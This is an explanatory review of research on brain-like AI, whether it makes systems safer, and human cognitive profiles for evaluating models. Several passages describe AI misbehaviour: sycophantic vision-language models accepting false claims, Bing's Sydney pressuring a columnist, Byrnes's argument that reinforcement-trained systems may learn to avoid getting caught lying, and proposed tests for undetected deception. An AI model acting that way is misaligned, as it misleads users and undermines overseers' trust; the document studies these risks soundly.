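In the video-game study, Oota and colleagues tested whether a model's activity matches a thinking person's brain especially well while the model is reasoning, as it might if written reasoning resembled human thought. They used Qwen3.5, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. For each brain image, they gave the model four frames covering about the last second and a half of play and asked it to analyse the situation and recommend a move. The model's activity predicted brain responses with an average correlation of 0.031 at the end of its final answer, compared with 0.012 at the end of the reasoning trace.

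This difference depends on which part of the reasoning trace the researchers measured. When they averaged the model's activity over the whole trace, the correlation rose to 0.036, about the same as for the final answer. The last word of a trace may be a poor summary of it. Explicit reasoning gave no clear advantage, but the result doesn't show that answers are more brain-like than reasoning.

All three correlations are tiny. A correlation of 0.031 corresponds to about 0.1% of the variance, though it is an average over the entire cortex, including regions that may have little to do with the game. Other vision-language models that did not write separate reasoning traces reached about 0.047. Oota and colleagues call the analysis preliminary because it covers one model and the traces vary in length.

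The model can write several paragraphs about one moment of play, while the player has to keep moving. Because fMRI blurs several seconds of the player's thinking together, even a high correlation would not show whether the model considered threats, goals and routes in the same order as the player. Faster recordings such as MEG, or eye movements showing what a player looked at before each move, would give better evidence of the order.

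### Training on timing

Few studies train a model to match human timing and then test whether it generalises better. De Varda, Hu, Oota and their colleagues all compared existing models with people. In image recognition, however, Huang and colleagues (2022) collected more than 200,000 human reaction times for *Measuring Human Perception to Improve Open Set Recognition* and added a training penalty that made a network's processing time for an image more consistent with people's. They report better accuracy on familiar categories and better detection of objects from categories the network had not learned.

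That result is promising for one type of network and one task, but it concerns how long people take to recognise something, not how they work through a problem. Reaction times also partly measure how difficult an image is, which developers can estimate in other ways, such as by measuring how often several ordinary networks disagree about it. If those estimates work as well in the training penalty, the improvement came from information about image difficulty, and human timing is unnecessary.

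For reasoning, the human data would have to include more than total time. A person who spends a minute on a puzzle might follow one line of thought steadily or abandon three, and only a record of the steps would show which. E and colleagues had no record of their participants' steps, so they had to invent them. Think-aloud recordings and eye-tracking would supply real steps, and a model trained on them could be tested on new problems against a model trained only on the same people's answers and response times.

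## Whether brain likeness makes AI systems safer

An AI system can get better at vision or reasoning without becoming less likely to cause harm, so the claim that brain likeness makes AI safer needs its own evidence. *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, the survey led by Mineault, makes the fullest case for it, mainly for future AI agents that act on their own. People cope with unfamiliar situations, work out what others mean and cooperate in large societies. If these traits come from the brain's structure and learning methods, engineers who understood both might be able to build the same traits into AI.

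The survey sorts the possible benefits into three categories from a framework that DeepMind introduced in 2018. Robustness means that a system copes safely with unexpected inputs, including adversarial ones. Specification means that it does what people intend, not just what they literally ask for. Assurance means that people can check that it works as intended.

The survey's seven proposals (one version lists eight) differ mainly in how much of the brain they would copy. The most thorough would simulate the brain in biophysical detail and so reproduce its safety-relevant traits along with everything else. A much more selective one would infer the goals that guide the brain's learning and give an AI similar goals. Training models on brain recordings falls somewhere between the two. Another proposal, to inspect AI models with methods from neuroscience, could work on a system that is nothing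 like a brain, so its success would not be evidence that brain likeness makes AI safer.

The Transmitter article *Does the solution to building safe artificial intelligence lie in the brain?*, by one of the survey's authors, restates the argument for a general audience. It acknowledges that researchers don't yet know why people resist adversarial images, how they balance competing rewards, or how they model other minds well enough to cooperate, which are the mechanisms engineers would have to copy.

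### Choosing what to copy

People also deceive each other, fight wars and favour their own group. The survey accepts that a faithful copy of the brain would reproduce these faults, and that using an admirable person such as Gandhi as the template would raise other problems. Even identical twins can lead very different lives, so a copy of a good person might not behave well in new circumstances. The survey therefore recommends copying only particular traits, such as robust perception and an understanding of other minds.

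Selective copying works only if the useful traits can be separated from the dangerous ones. That seems plausible for recognising objects but less so for understanding other minds, because the same ability that would help an AI understand what its user wants would also help it manipulate them. The survey favours methods that improve safety without greatly increasing capability, and copying this ability could easily increase both.

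Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher who studies the brain's algorithms, offers a reason to think that copying human intelligence would not copy human kindness. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem, which learns during an animal's lifetime, and a steering subsystem, which guides that learning, according to Asterisk's *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*. In *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* (2026), Byrnes places the steering subsystem in the hypothalamus and brainstem. It supplies innate drives that make pain bad and eating when hungry good, much like the reward function in reinforcement learning.

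Byrnes thinks that desires for friendship and justice ultimately come from these drives too. He points to small groups of cells in the rodent hypothalamus that control aggression, and others that control parenting. He also argues that MuZero, an AI system that learns by planning and reinforcement, would act at random forever if programmers set its reward to zero in every situation, and would never start fighting for justice. On this view, engineers could reproduce the brain's learning methods, add any reward they liked, and end up with a system that learns like a person but doesn't care about people.

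Most of the brain recordings used to train AI so far come from the cortex, which Byrnes assigns to the learning subsystem. A model trained to match them might copy what the cortex represents but little of what motivates a person. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to dispute his division between learning and drives, because they think evolution built specialised abilities into the cortex itself. If they are right, the two would be harder to separate.

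Today's language models get some human-like restraint without any brain data. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that they are less ruthless than pure reward-maximisers because they learn mainly by imitating people. He expects systems that rely more on reinforcement learning and planning to lose this restraint. Such a system might turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". A commenter on the post suggests that a model that starts from imitation could keep human-like goals as it learns to plan.

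Byrnes has also tried to work out which human drives an AI should have. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), he would keep two: sympathy, which makes other people's pleasure rewarding, and the desire for approval, which can develop into pride in being honest or helpful. He would leave out the pleasure people take in an enemy's suffering and in picking fights.

Even the two good drives, sympathy and the desire for approval, could go wrong. A powerful AI with only sympathy might keep everyone on heroin, since it would care only about how people feel. It might also sympathize with teddy bears, or fail to sympathize with people. A desire for approval makes the heroin outcome less likely by giving the AI a reason to respect norms and other people's wishes, but seeming honest may be easier to learn than being honest. Human honesty may also depend partly on the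 chance of getting caught, which would disappear if the AI were far more capable than the people around it. Byrnes thinks pride in honesty could survive that imbalance, but only under certain conditions, and he doesn't yet have a complete design.

### Understanding values and acting on them

A more modest claim is that human-like representations help an AI learn what people value. *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) tested this with 50 short descriptions of actions. People rated how moral each action was and how similar it was to the others.

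The learners were simple statistical programs. Each received a fixed table of similarities between the actions, taken from a language model. On each of 1,000 turns, it chose one of ten actions and received a reward close to the human rating of its choice. It could try only 25 of the actions during this phase, and then had to choose among the other 25 without further learning.

The table lets the program apply one rating to other actions. With a single rated action, and ratings centred on zero, the calculation reduces to

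predicted rating = similarity × known rating

Suppose stealing sweets has a rating of −2. If the program's table gives stealing a colleague's lunch a similarity of 0.8 to stealing sweets, the program predicts a rating of −1.6 and avoids the theft. If the similarity is only 0.1, the program predicts −0.2 and may learn that people object only after stealing the lunch.

Programs with more human-like similarity tables earned higher rewards and chose fewer immoral actions, including among actions they hadn't tried. Performance also improved when the researchers gradually moved a language model's table towards the human one, which is better evidence than a comparison of finished models. When, as a control, they instead rewarded the programs for the number of characters in each description, the human table was no longer the best, so human-like similarities don't help with every task.

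The effect was much weaker in language models. When nine of them chose actions by reading the descriptions and past rewards, the correlation between human-like similarity judgements and reward was only 0.1. Most of these models averaged less than one immoral action per run, so there was little room for improvement. The correlations in the study's simulations were 0.65 to 0.75, but the researchers had computed the ideal similarity table there from the moral scores, so the best simulated learners started with information about the answers.

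The formula also shows why this kind of likeness cannot make a system good: the ratings determine which values the program learns, and the table affects how fast it learns them. If someone reverses the sign of every rating, every prediction reverses too, and a program with a human-like table learns to steal as quickly as it would have learned not to. Wynn and colleagues describe human-like representations as helpful "although not sufficient". They also note that their ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States.

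In *Inducing Human-like Biases in Moral Reasoning Language Models*, Karpov, Cho and colleagues (2024) trained four language models, with 108 to 864 million parameters, on brain recordings, on a set of moral questions called ETHICS, or on both. The recordings came from people who read short scenarios in a scanner and rated how moral or immoral each action was.

The training did not make the models significantly more brain-like. The largest model, DeBERTa, had an average brain score of 0.271 before training and 0.273 after training on both kinds of data, while RoBERTa's score fell from 0.173 to 0.156. The models also predicted brain activity no better in the regions of interest than in the visual regions used as a control. Adding the recordings changed average accuracy on ETHICS by between +2.8 and −11.2 percentage points, depending on the model. Accuracy varied so much between individual runs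 that these changes are weak evidence of any effect.

The training never produced brain-like moral representations, so this result doesn't show that they are useless. Even a clear gain on ETHICS would have shown only that a model had become better at labelling an action as wrong, and a system can label an action as wrong and still take it.

### Early visual cortex and sycophancy

*Gaslight, Gatekeep, V1-V3* measured sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user at the expense of the truth, in 12 open vision-language models. The researchers showed the models photographs and made a false claim about each photograph, such as that a visible dog wasn't there. If a model disagreed, they pressed harder in a second message. Each model faced 6,400 of these challenges.

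The researchers also measured how well each model's vision component predicted fMRI responses from the eight people in the Natural Scenes Dataset. These brain scores had no significant relationship with sycophancy across the whole visual cortex. In the early visual areas, models with higher scores gave in less often (correlation −0.441). The researchers consider this result reliable because a 95% confidence interval, from −0.740 to −0.031, excludes zero. But their permutation test gave a one-sided *p* of 0.071, which is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and early visual cortex was one of six regions they tested.

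The relationship was strongest for claims that a visible object was absent, with a correlation of −0.597 and a *p* of 0.040. That was the only significant result among 30 combinations of brain region and type of claim. If the tests were independent and no real relationship existed, chance alone would be expected to produce one or two significant results. The study also stresses that the main correlation stayed negative in all 12 calculations that each left out one model. This is weaker support than it sounds, because any two of those calculations share ten models.

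Six of the 12 models show how loose the relationship is.

| Model | Early visual brain score | False claims accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.362 | 73.1% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 0.356 | 60.2% |
| SmolVLM-500M | 0.350 | 3.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 0.340 | 8.5% |
| SmolVLM-256M | 0.329 | 98.6% |
| PaliGemma2-10B | 0.273 | 99.5% |

The two models with the highest brain scores accepted most of the false claims. Qwen2.5-VL-3B accepted far fewer than its predecessor, Qwen2-VL-2B, despite a lower brain score. The brain score did not cover the language part of each model, which produces the answer. Differences in how developers trained that part could easily explain these results.

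Another problem with the test is that every claim was false, so a model that disagreed with everything would look perfectly resistant without using the picture. Three models accepted exactly 80.7% of the first claims even though they don't all use the same vision component, so they may have been reacting to the wording of the messages and not to the photographs.

The right next step, as the study proposes, is to train vision components to match early visual cortex and measure sycophancy again. The language component should stay the same, and other copies should train on shuffled brain recordings and on a non-brain target such as pixel similarity. Half the claims should be true, so that a model scores well only if it can tell true claims from false ones.

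### Would people foresee human-like failures?

*NeuroAI for AI Safety* also argues that a human-like system would be familiar, and that people have experience dealing with human intelligence. Byrnes sees a similar advantage in copying human drives, since developers could use what they know about people to help imagine what might go wrong.

Familiar behaviour isn't always predictable, though. The Transmitter's article gives the example of Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing search engine, which told a *New York Times* columnist in 2023 that it loved him and tried to persuade him to leave his wife. People sometimes behave like that, but few would have expected it from a search assistant.

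Familiarity could also make people trust a system too much. *6 reasons why "alignment-is-hard" discourse seems alien*, another essay by Byrnes, describes the human intuitions that kindness and deference are natural and callous manipulation is a strange exception. These intuitions work reasonably well with most people. Someone who applies them to an AI because it makes human-like mistakes could miss how its motives differ from a person's.

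Suppose two AI systems each make 10 mistakes in 100 tasks. Users of the more human-like system predict seven of its mistakes, trust it on everything else and miss the other three. Users of the less human-like system predict only four, but they are wary enough to check half of the remaining tasks, so they catch three more and also miss three. The more human-like system saves its users time, but they miss just as many mistakes.

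An experiment could measure both effects. Participants would watch two equally accurate systems, one trained on brain data and the other on a good substitute for it, then predict where each would fail on new tasks and decide which answers to check. The brain-trained system would be safer in this respect if its users missed fewer serious mistakes, including on tasks unlike those they had watched.

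### Testing for safer motives

To find out whether a system has safer motives, which tests of knowledge cannot show, researchers would need situations in which it can gain by deceiving someone and has good reason to think that nobody will find out. They could compare a brain-trained model with copies trained either on shuffled brain recordings or on what the same people said and chose. The models should be about equally capable, since a more capable one might behave better only because it understands instructions better, or might hide its deception more successfully. Researchers should also try to retrain each model towards harmful goals. If the brain-trained model learned those goals faster, as Wynn's formula suggests it might, the property that helps well-meaning users teach it would also help malicious ones.

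Foresight Institute's *Neuro-Alignment Gauge* describes a 2026 project that would instead use brain likeness as a safety test. The plan is to train a model to decode brain activity and then measure the "cognitive distance" between an AI's representations and human imagination. The project has announced no results. To justify using that distance as a safety measure, it would have to show that the gauge can distinguish a model trained to deceive from an otherwise identical honest one.

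## Human cognitive profiles as a yardstick for evaluation

Evaluators can compare AI with people without trying to make AI more humanlike. With a cognitive profile, they compare separate scores for abilities such as reasoning, memory and vision instead of one overall score.

To make a profile, evaluators choose a list of abilities, build tests for each, give the tests to people to establish norms, and compare the model's scores with those norms. The norms matter as much as the tests, because the same gap in scores can mean different things depending on how much people vary. For example, a model might score six points below the human average on two tests. On one, people average 95% with a standard deviation of 2 points, so the model is three standard deviations below average and worse than almost everyone. On the other, people average 50% with a standard deviation of 20 points, so the model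 beats about 38% of them.

The results also depend on which people a model is compared with. Morris and colleagues, whose jaggedness index compares models with people, say evaluators can use either average adults or experts. Their example uses both, comparing Gemini 2.5 Pro with experts in maths and with the general human average in visual reasoning. This probably understates how uneven the model was, since its lead in maths would be even larger against average adults.

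### Ten abilities, ten points each

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and depth of its cognitive abilities. Its list of ten abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed over a century by finding groups of tests on which the same people tend to do well. Each ability is worth 10 points out of 100.

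| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

A model that scored 5.7 out of 10 in every area would have the same total as GPT-5. It would be mediocre at mathematics but could remember some of yesterday's conversation, while GPT-5 scored 10 in mathematics and zero in storing new memories. The total rose by 30 points from GPT-4 to GPT-5, but none of the gain came from storing memories, retrieving them or speed.

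*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects that adding up the scores lets strength in one ability hide the complete absence of another. A geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores and takes the tenth root, would avoid this, but it would give both models zero and hide the progress between them. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that the total can mislead and recommend reporting the whole profile.

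The table stops at GPT-5, so it does not describe current systems such as GPT-6 Astra. It also leaves out some of what users experience, because developers make up for missing long-term memory by giving models very long inputs or letting them search stored documents. Hendrycks and colleagues call these workarounds "capability contortions" and argue that they use a lot of computation and fail on tasks that need weeks of accumulated context. For shorter tasks, an assistant that looks up its notes may remember well enough.

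Although the scheme is based on psychology, it largely skips collecting norms. Graders judge how many of the listed tasks a model can do, and different graders may reach different totals. A score of 100 means mastery of all ten areas, which is more than a college degree implies. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) argues that using an existing theory has an advantage, because nobody can quietly drop an ability after seeing a model fail at it. But evaluators still have to choose how to adapt the tests for AI and how much weight to give each one.

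### Rating the questions

*General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) bases its evaluation on what questions demand instead of on human scores. It introduces 18 scales, including logical reasoning, metacognition and knowledge of the natural sciences, and rates how much of each a question demands, from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o applied the scales to 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, and its ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people.

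A model's ability on a scale is roughly the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions that demand no more of anything else. The researchers fit an S-shaped curve, which in its simplest form is

*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(*s*(*d* − *a*)))

where *d* is the demand, *a* the ability and *s* the steepness of the curve. A large Llama model had an ability of 4.3 in natural science. If *s* were 1, it would answer 79% of level 3 questions correctly and 33% of level 5 questions. Adding more hard questions to the test would lower its average score but leave its ability at 4.3.

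These profiles can explain results that otherwise look contradictory. DeepSeek-R1-Distilled-Qwen-14B scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks that all supposedly test reasoning. The average, 56%, is not much use for deciding how to use the model. Its abilities in quantitative, logical and inductive reasoning were between 4.2 and 4.5. Typical questions in the first benchmark require 2 or less on those scales, while those in the last require about 4 or 5. The third benchmark, GPQA, involves easier reasoning than the second, but its questions also require a lot of scientific knowledge.

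The ratings also showed that benchmarks often don't measure what their developers say they do. To pass the researchers' check, a benchmark had to place widely varying demands on the abilities it was meant to test and low demands on all others. None of the 20 passed. MedCalcBench, for example, is supposed to test medical calculation, but the demand that varied widely enough was for finding the relevant details in the text.

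### What AI companies test at launch

Mineault and colleagues asked which abilities AI companies measure when they release a model. They collected 37 benchmarks from the launch documents of Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, all from late 2025. They had GPT-5.2 assign each benchmark to one of the three tiers they had used for brain datasets, based on the highest-tier ability the benchmark was designed to test. They repeated the sorting 50 times to check that it was stable.

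Almost all the benchmarks fell in the middle tier, which includes planning and logical reasoning. The two clear exceptions were ARC-AGI-2, which requires a model to work out unfamiliar rules, and τ²-bench, which tests cooperation with customers. The benchmarks therefore did little to test metacognition, cognitive flexibility and social reasoning. GPT-4's launch suite had included several tests of the top tier, the abilities AI has largely mastered, so companies had moved on to harder tests without reaching the bottom tier.

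Part of this result follows from the definitions, since few benchmarks would probably test a tier defined as "rarely explored". Sorting benchmarks by what they were designed to test can also miss what they require in practice. Zhou and colleagues found that some mathematics and reasoning benchmarks require a moderate amount of metacognition, such as recognising which information is relevant, although their developers had not set out to test it. The two surveys agree on social reasoning, since most of the benchmarks that Zhou and colleagues rated required none.

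Mineault and colleagues revised their paper in August 2026 but added no 2026 releases, so it remains unclear whether launch suites have become broader. Research outside those suites has continued. In March, the newsletter Import AI (2026) reported that Google DeepMind had published a "cognitive taxonomy" for assessing machine intelligence.

Other studies have measured metacognition directly. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks before trying it. Most did better than chance at predicting which tasks they would solve, but only the Claude models showed a trend of improvement. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) compared 12 models' confidence with their accuracy on standard tasks. Eleven were overconfident, by 10 to 41 percentage points, while Claude was slightly underconfident. For most of the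 models, estimates of how much effort a task would take predicted performance better than confidence did, so a low metacognition score may partly reflect how the evaluator phrased the question.

### Do the scores predict anything else?

Short ability tests are useful for people because a score on one test helps to predict scores on others. If two tests have a correlation of *r*, the best linear prediction is

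predicted score on test B = *r* × score on test A

with both scores in standard deviations from the average. Suppose mathematics and visual puzzles have a correlation of 0.6 in people. A person with Gemini 2.5 Pro's mathematics score of 1.99 should then be about 1.2 standard deviations above average on the puzzles, but the model was 1.02 below. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about 3 in 1,000 people as good at mathematics would do that badly. For its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, the prediction is 1.4 and the actual score was 0.47, which is unremarkable, since about one such person in eight would do as badly or worse. On these two tests, the human pattern was a poor guide to the first model and a tolerable one to the second.

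There is little evidence that human ability factors hold in AI models. In their preprint, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) point out that the factors researchers extracted from language models changed within months. A factor describes how scores vary across a population, and the population of AI models changes with every release. Zhou and colleagues also consider working memory and processing speed uninformative about AI, although these make up a fifth of the total score in *A Definition of AGI*.

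Hendrycks and colleagues cite research showing that many capabilities improve together as training computation increases. That would make abilities correlate across models, much as they do across people. But this correlation could mean only that larger models are better at most things, which doesn't help a user predict where a particular model will fail. *Predicting Language Models' Success at Zero-Shot Probabilistic Prediction* (2025) found that a model's accuracy varied widely even between prediction tasks from the same data set. Being good at a subject did not explain the differences, so the study recommends validating a model on each task separately.

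Demand ratings predict a model's successes better than its average score does. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple program on each model's past results to predict whether the model would answer a question correctly, using the question's 18 ratings and a measure of how easy its answer is to guess. Given one question the model got right and one it got wrong, the program gave the first a higher chance of success 84% of the time for familiar kinds of question, 81% for new tasks and 75% for entirely new benchmarks. The model's average score gives every question the same chance, so it does no better than guessing, at 50%.

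This is good evidence that some kind of profile can predict performance on unfamiliar material. It is weaker evidence about human norms, because the program used no human scores and needed thousands of the model's own results. The 15 models were also old, with OpenAI's o1 the strongest, and few of the questions were hard enough to test the limits of the best models.

Researchers could test the human scheme directly by giving all ten parts to many current models and checking whether the scores predict success at practical work better than training compute alone does. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that a peak or dip in a cognitive profile is hard to interpret without such validation.

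### What people expect a model to do

People usually judge an AI system by trying a few questions and generalising from the answers, rather than by consulting a profile of its abilities. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence that they aren't. *Human Learning about AI* (Dreyfuss and Raux, 2024) found that people also assume that what is hard for humans is hard for AI, which distorts their decisions about when to use it.

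These habits can make a better model less useful. Suppose one model can answer only arithmetic questions, and its user learns to ask it nothing else. It gets 100 out of 100 right. A second model can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus. Its user sees it handle the harder subject, trusts it with all three, and gets 200 correct answers out of 300. The more capable model has an error rate in use of one third, compared with zero for the first. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, give a version of this example and prove that such a reversal is always possible when people choose the questions.

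They also collected 18,972 judgements covering 79 tasks. Each participant estimated how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, saw its answer to a different question, and could then revise the estimate. The researchers trained a small model, BERT, to predict these revisions and used it to estimate what people would expect of eight language models. They scored each expectation as

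*yb* + α(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*)

where *y* is 1 if the language model was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the person's estimated confidence in it, and α is the cost of trusting a wrong answer. With α at 1, GPT-4 matched people's expectations best, scoring 0.569. With α at 99, for a user who wants to be 99% sure, it came last.

The data show that reversal, but it is very small. GPT-4 scored 0.379 and Alpaca, a far weaker model, scored 0.392. At that setting the result depends almost entirely on the questions a model gets wrong, so the scores imply that people would have been a little over 60% confident in either model's wrong answers. The gap is one or two percentage points, estimated from 500 pairs of questions. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4's much greater ability did not make its mistakes easier to foresee. Vafa and colleagues also note that people's expectations may change with experience,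 and participants saw only one answer before judging.

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* describes an experiment in which 577 people used an AI tool to make diagrams. They used it less when it made more errors, but errors on easy diagrams did not reduce use significantly more than errors on hard ones. The experiment measured how much people relied on the tool, and they could have kept using it even if they couldn't predict its errors.

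### Uneven abilities, safety and usability

*A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) argues that a model can be very good on average but hard to use if users can't tell where it is reliable. Morris and colleagues, whose report gives their own views and not Google DeepMind's official policy, want developers to publish jaggedness profiles so that users can decide when to trust a model. They also suggest measuring the unevenness that users experience, which may differ from benchmark results because people vary in how well they write prompts. They acknowledge that the extra information might confuse some users.

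Morris and colleagues argue that uneven abilities can make an AI system more dangerous in some ways and safer in others. A model with superhuman scientific skill but little common sense might pursue a narrow goal without anticipating the harm. But a model with serious gaps needs people's help to finish a complicated plan, which gives them a chance to stop it. Making abilities more even could therefore reduce accidents while making it easier for a system to act without human help. They present these as hypotheses for future research, and anyone who tries to reduce unevenness with data on human thought should test for both effects.

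A low jaggedness index isn't a sign of safety. The index is zero for a model that is two standard deviations worse than people at everything and also for one that is two standard deviations better, so evaluators also need to know the level of each ability.

### Where human norms belong

Human norms are appropriate when the goal is to compare AI with people. A hospital deciding whether software can take over a task from its staff needs to know how often the staff make mistakes on that task, which a test of general cognitive ability doesn't measure. Researchers tracking how close AI has come to human breadth can reasonably use the ten-ability profile. A theory of human abilities also gives evaluators a checklist of what to test, as long as they don't treat a non-human way of succeeding as a failure.

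Human norms are much less suitable for predicting whether a model will succeed at a new task. Evaluators should test the task directly if possible, and otherwise compare its demands with the model's record. Tests capped at human level also can't be used to rank models above that level. GPT-5 had full marks in mathematics in 2025, so a later model could be far better at mathematics without scoring higher.

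Dangerous capabilities need absolute thresholds. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that an AI able to create a pandemic pathogen or run cyberattacks on power grids could arrive before one that matches a well-educated adult at everything. Such a system might still score zero for long-term memory, and its total score would not reflect the danger.
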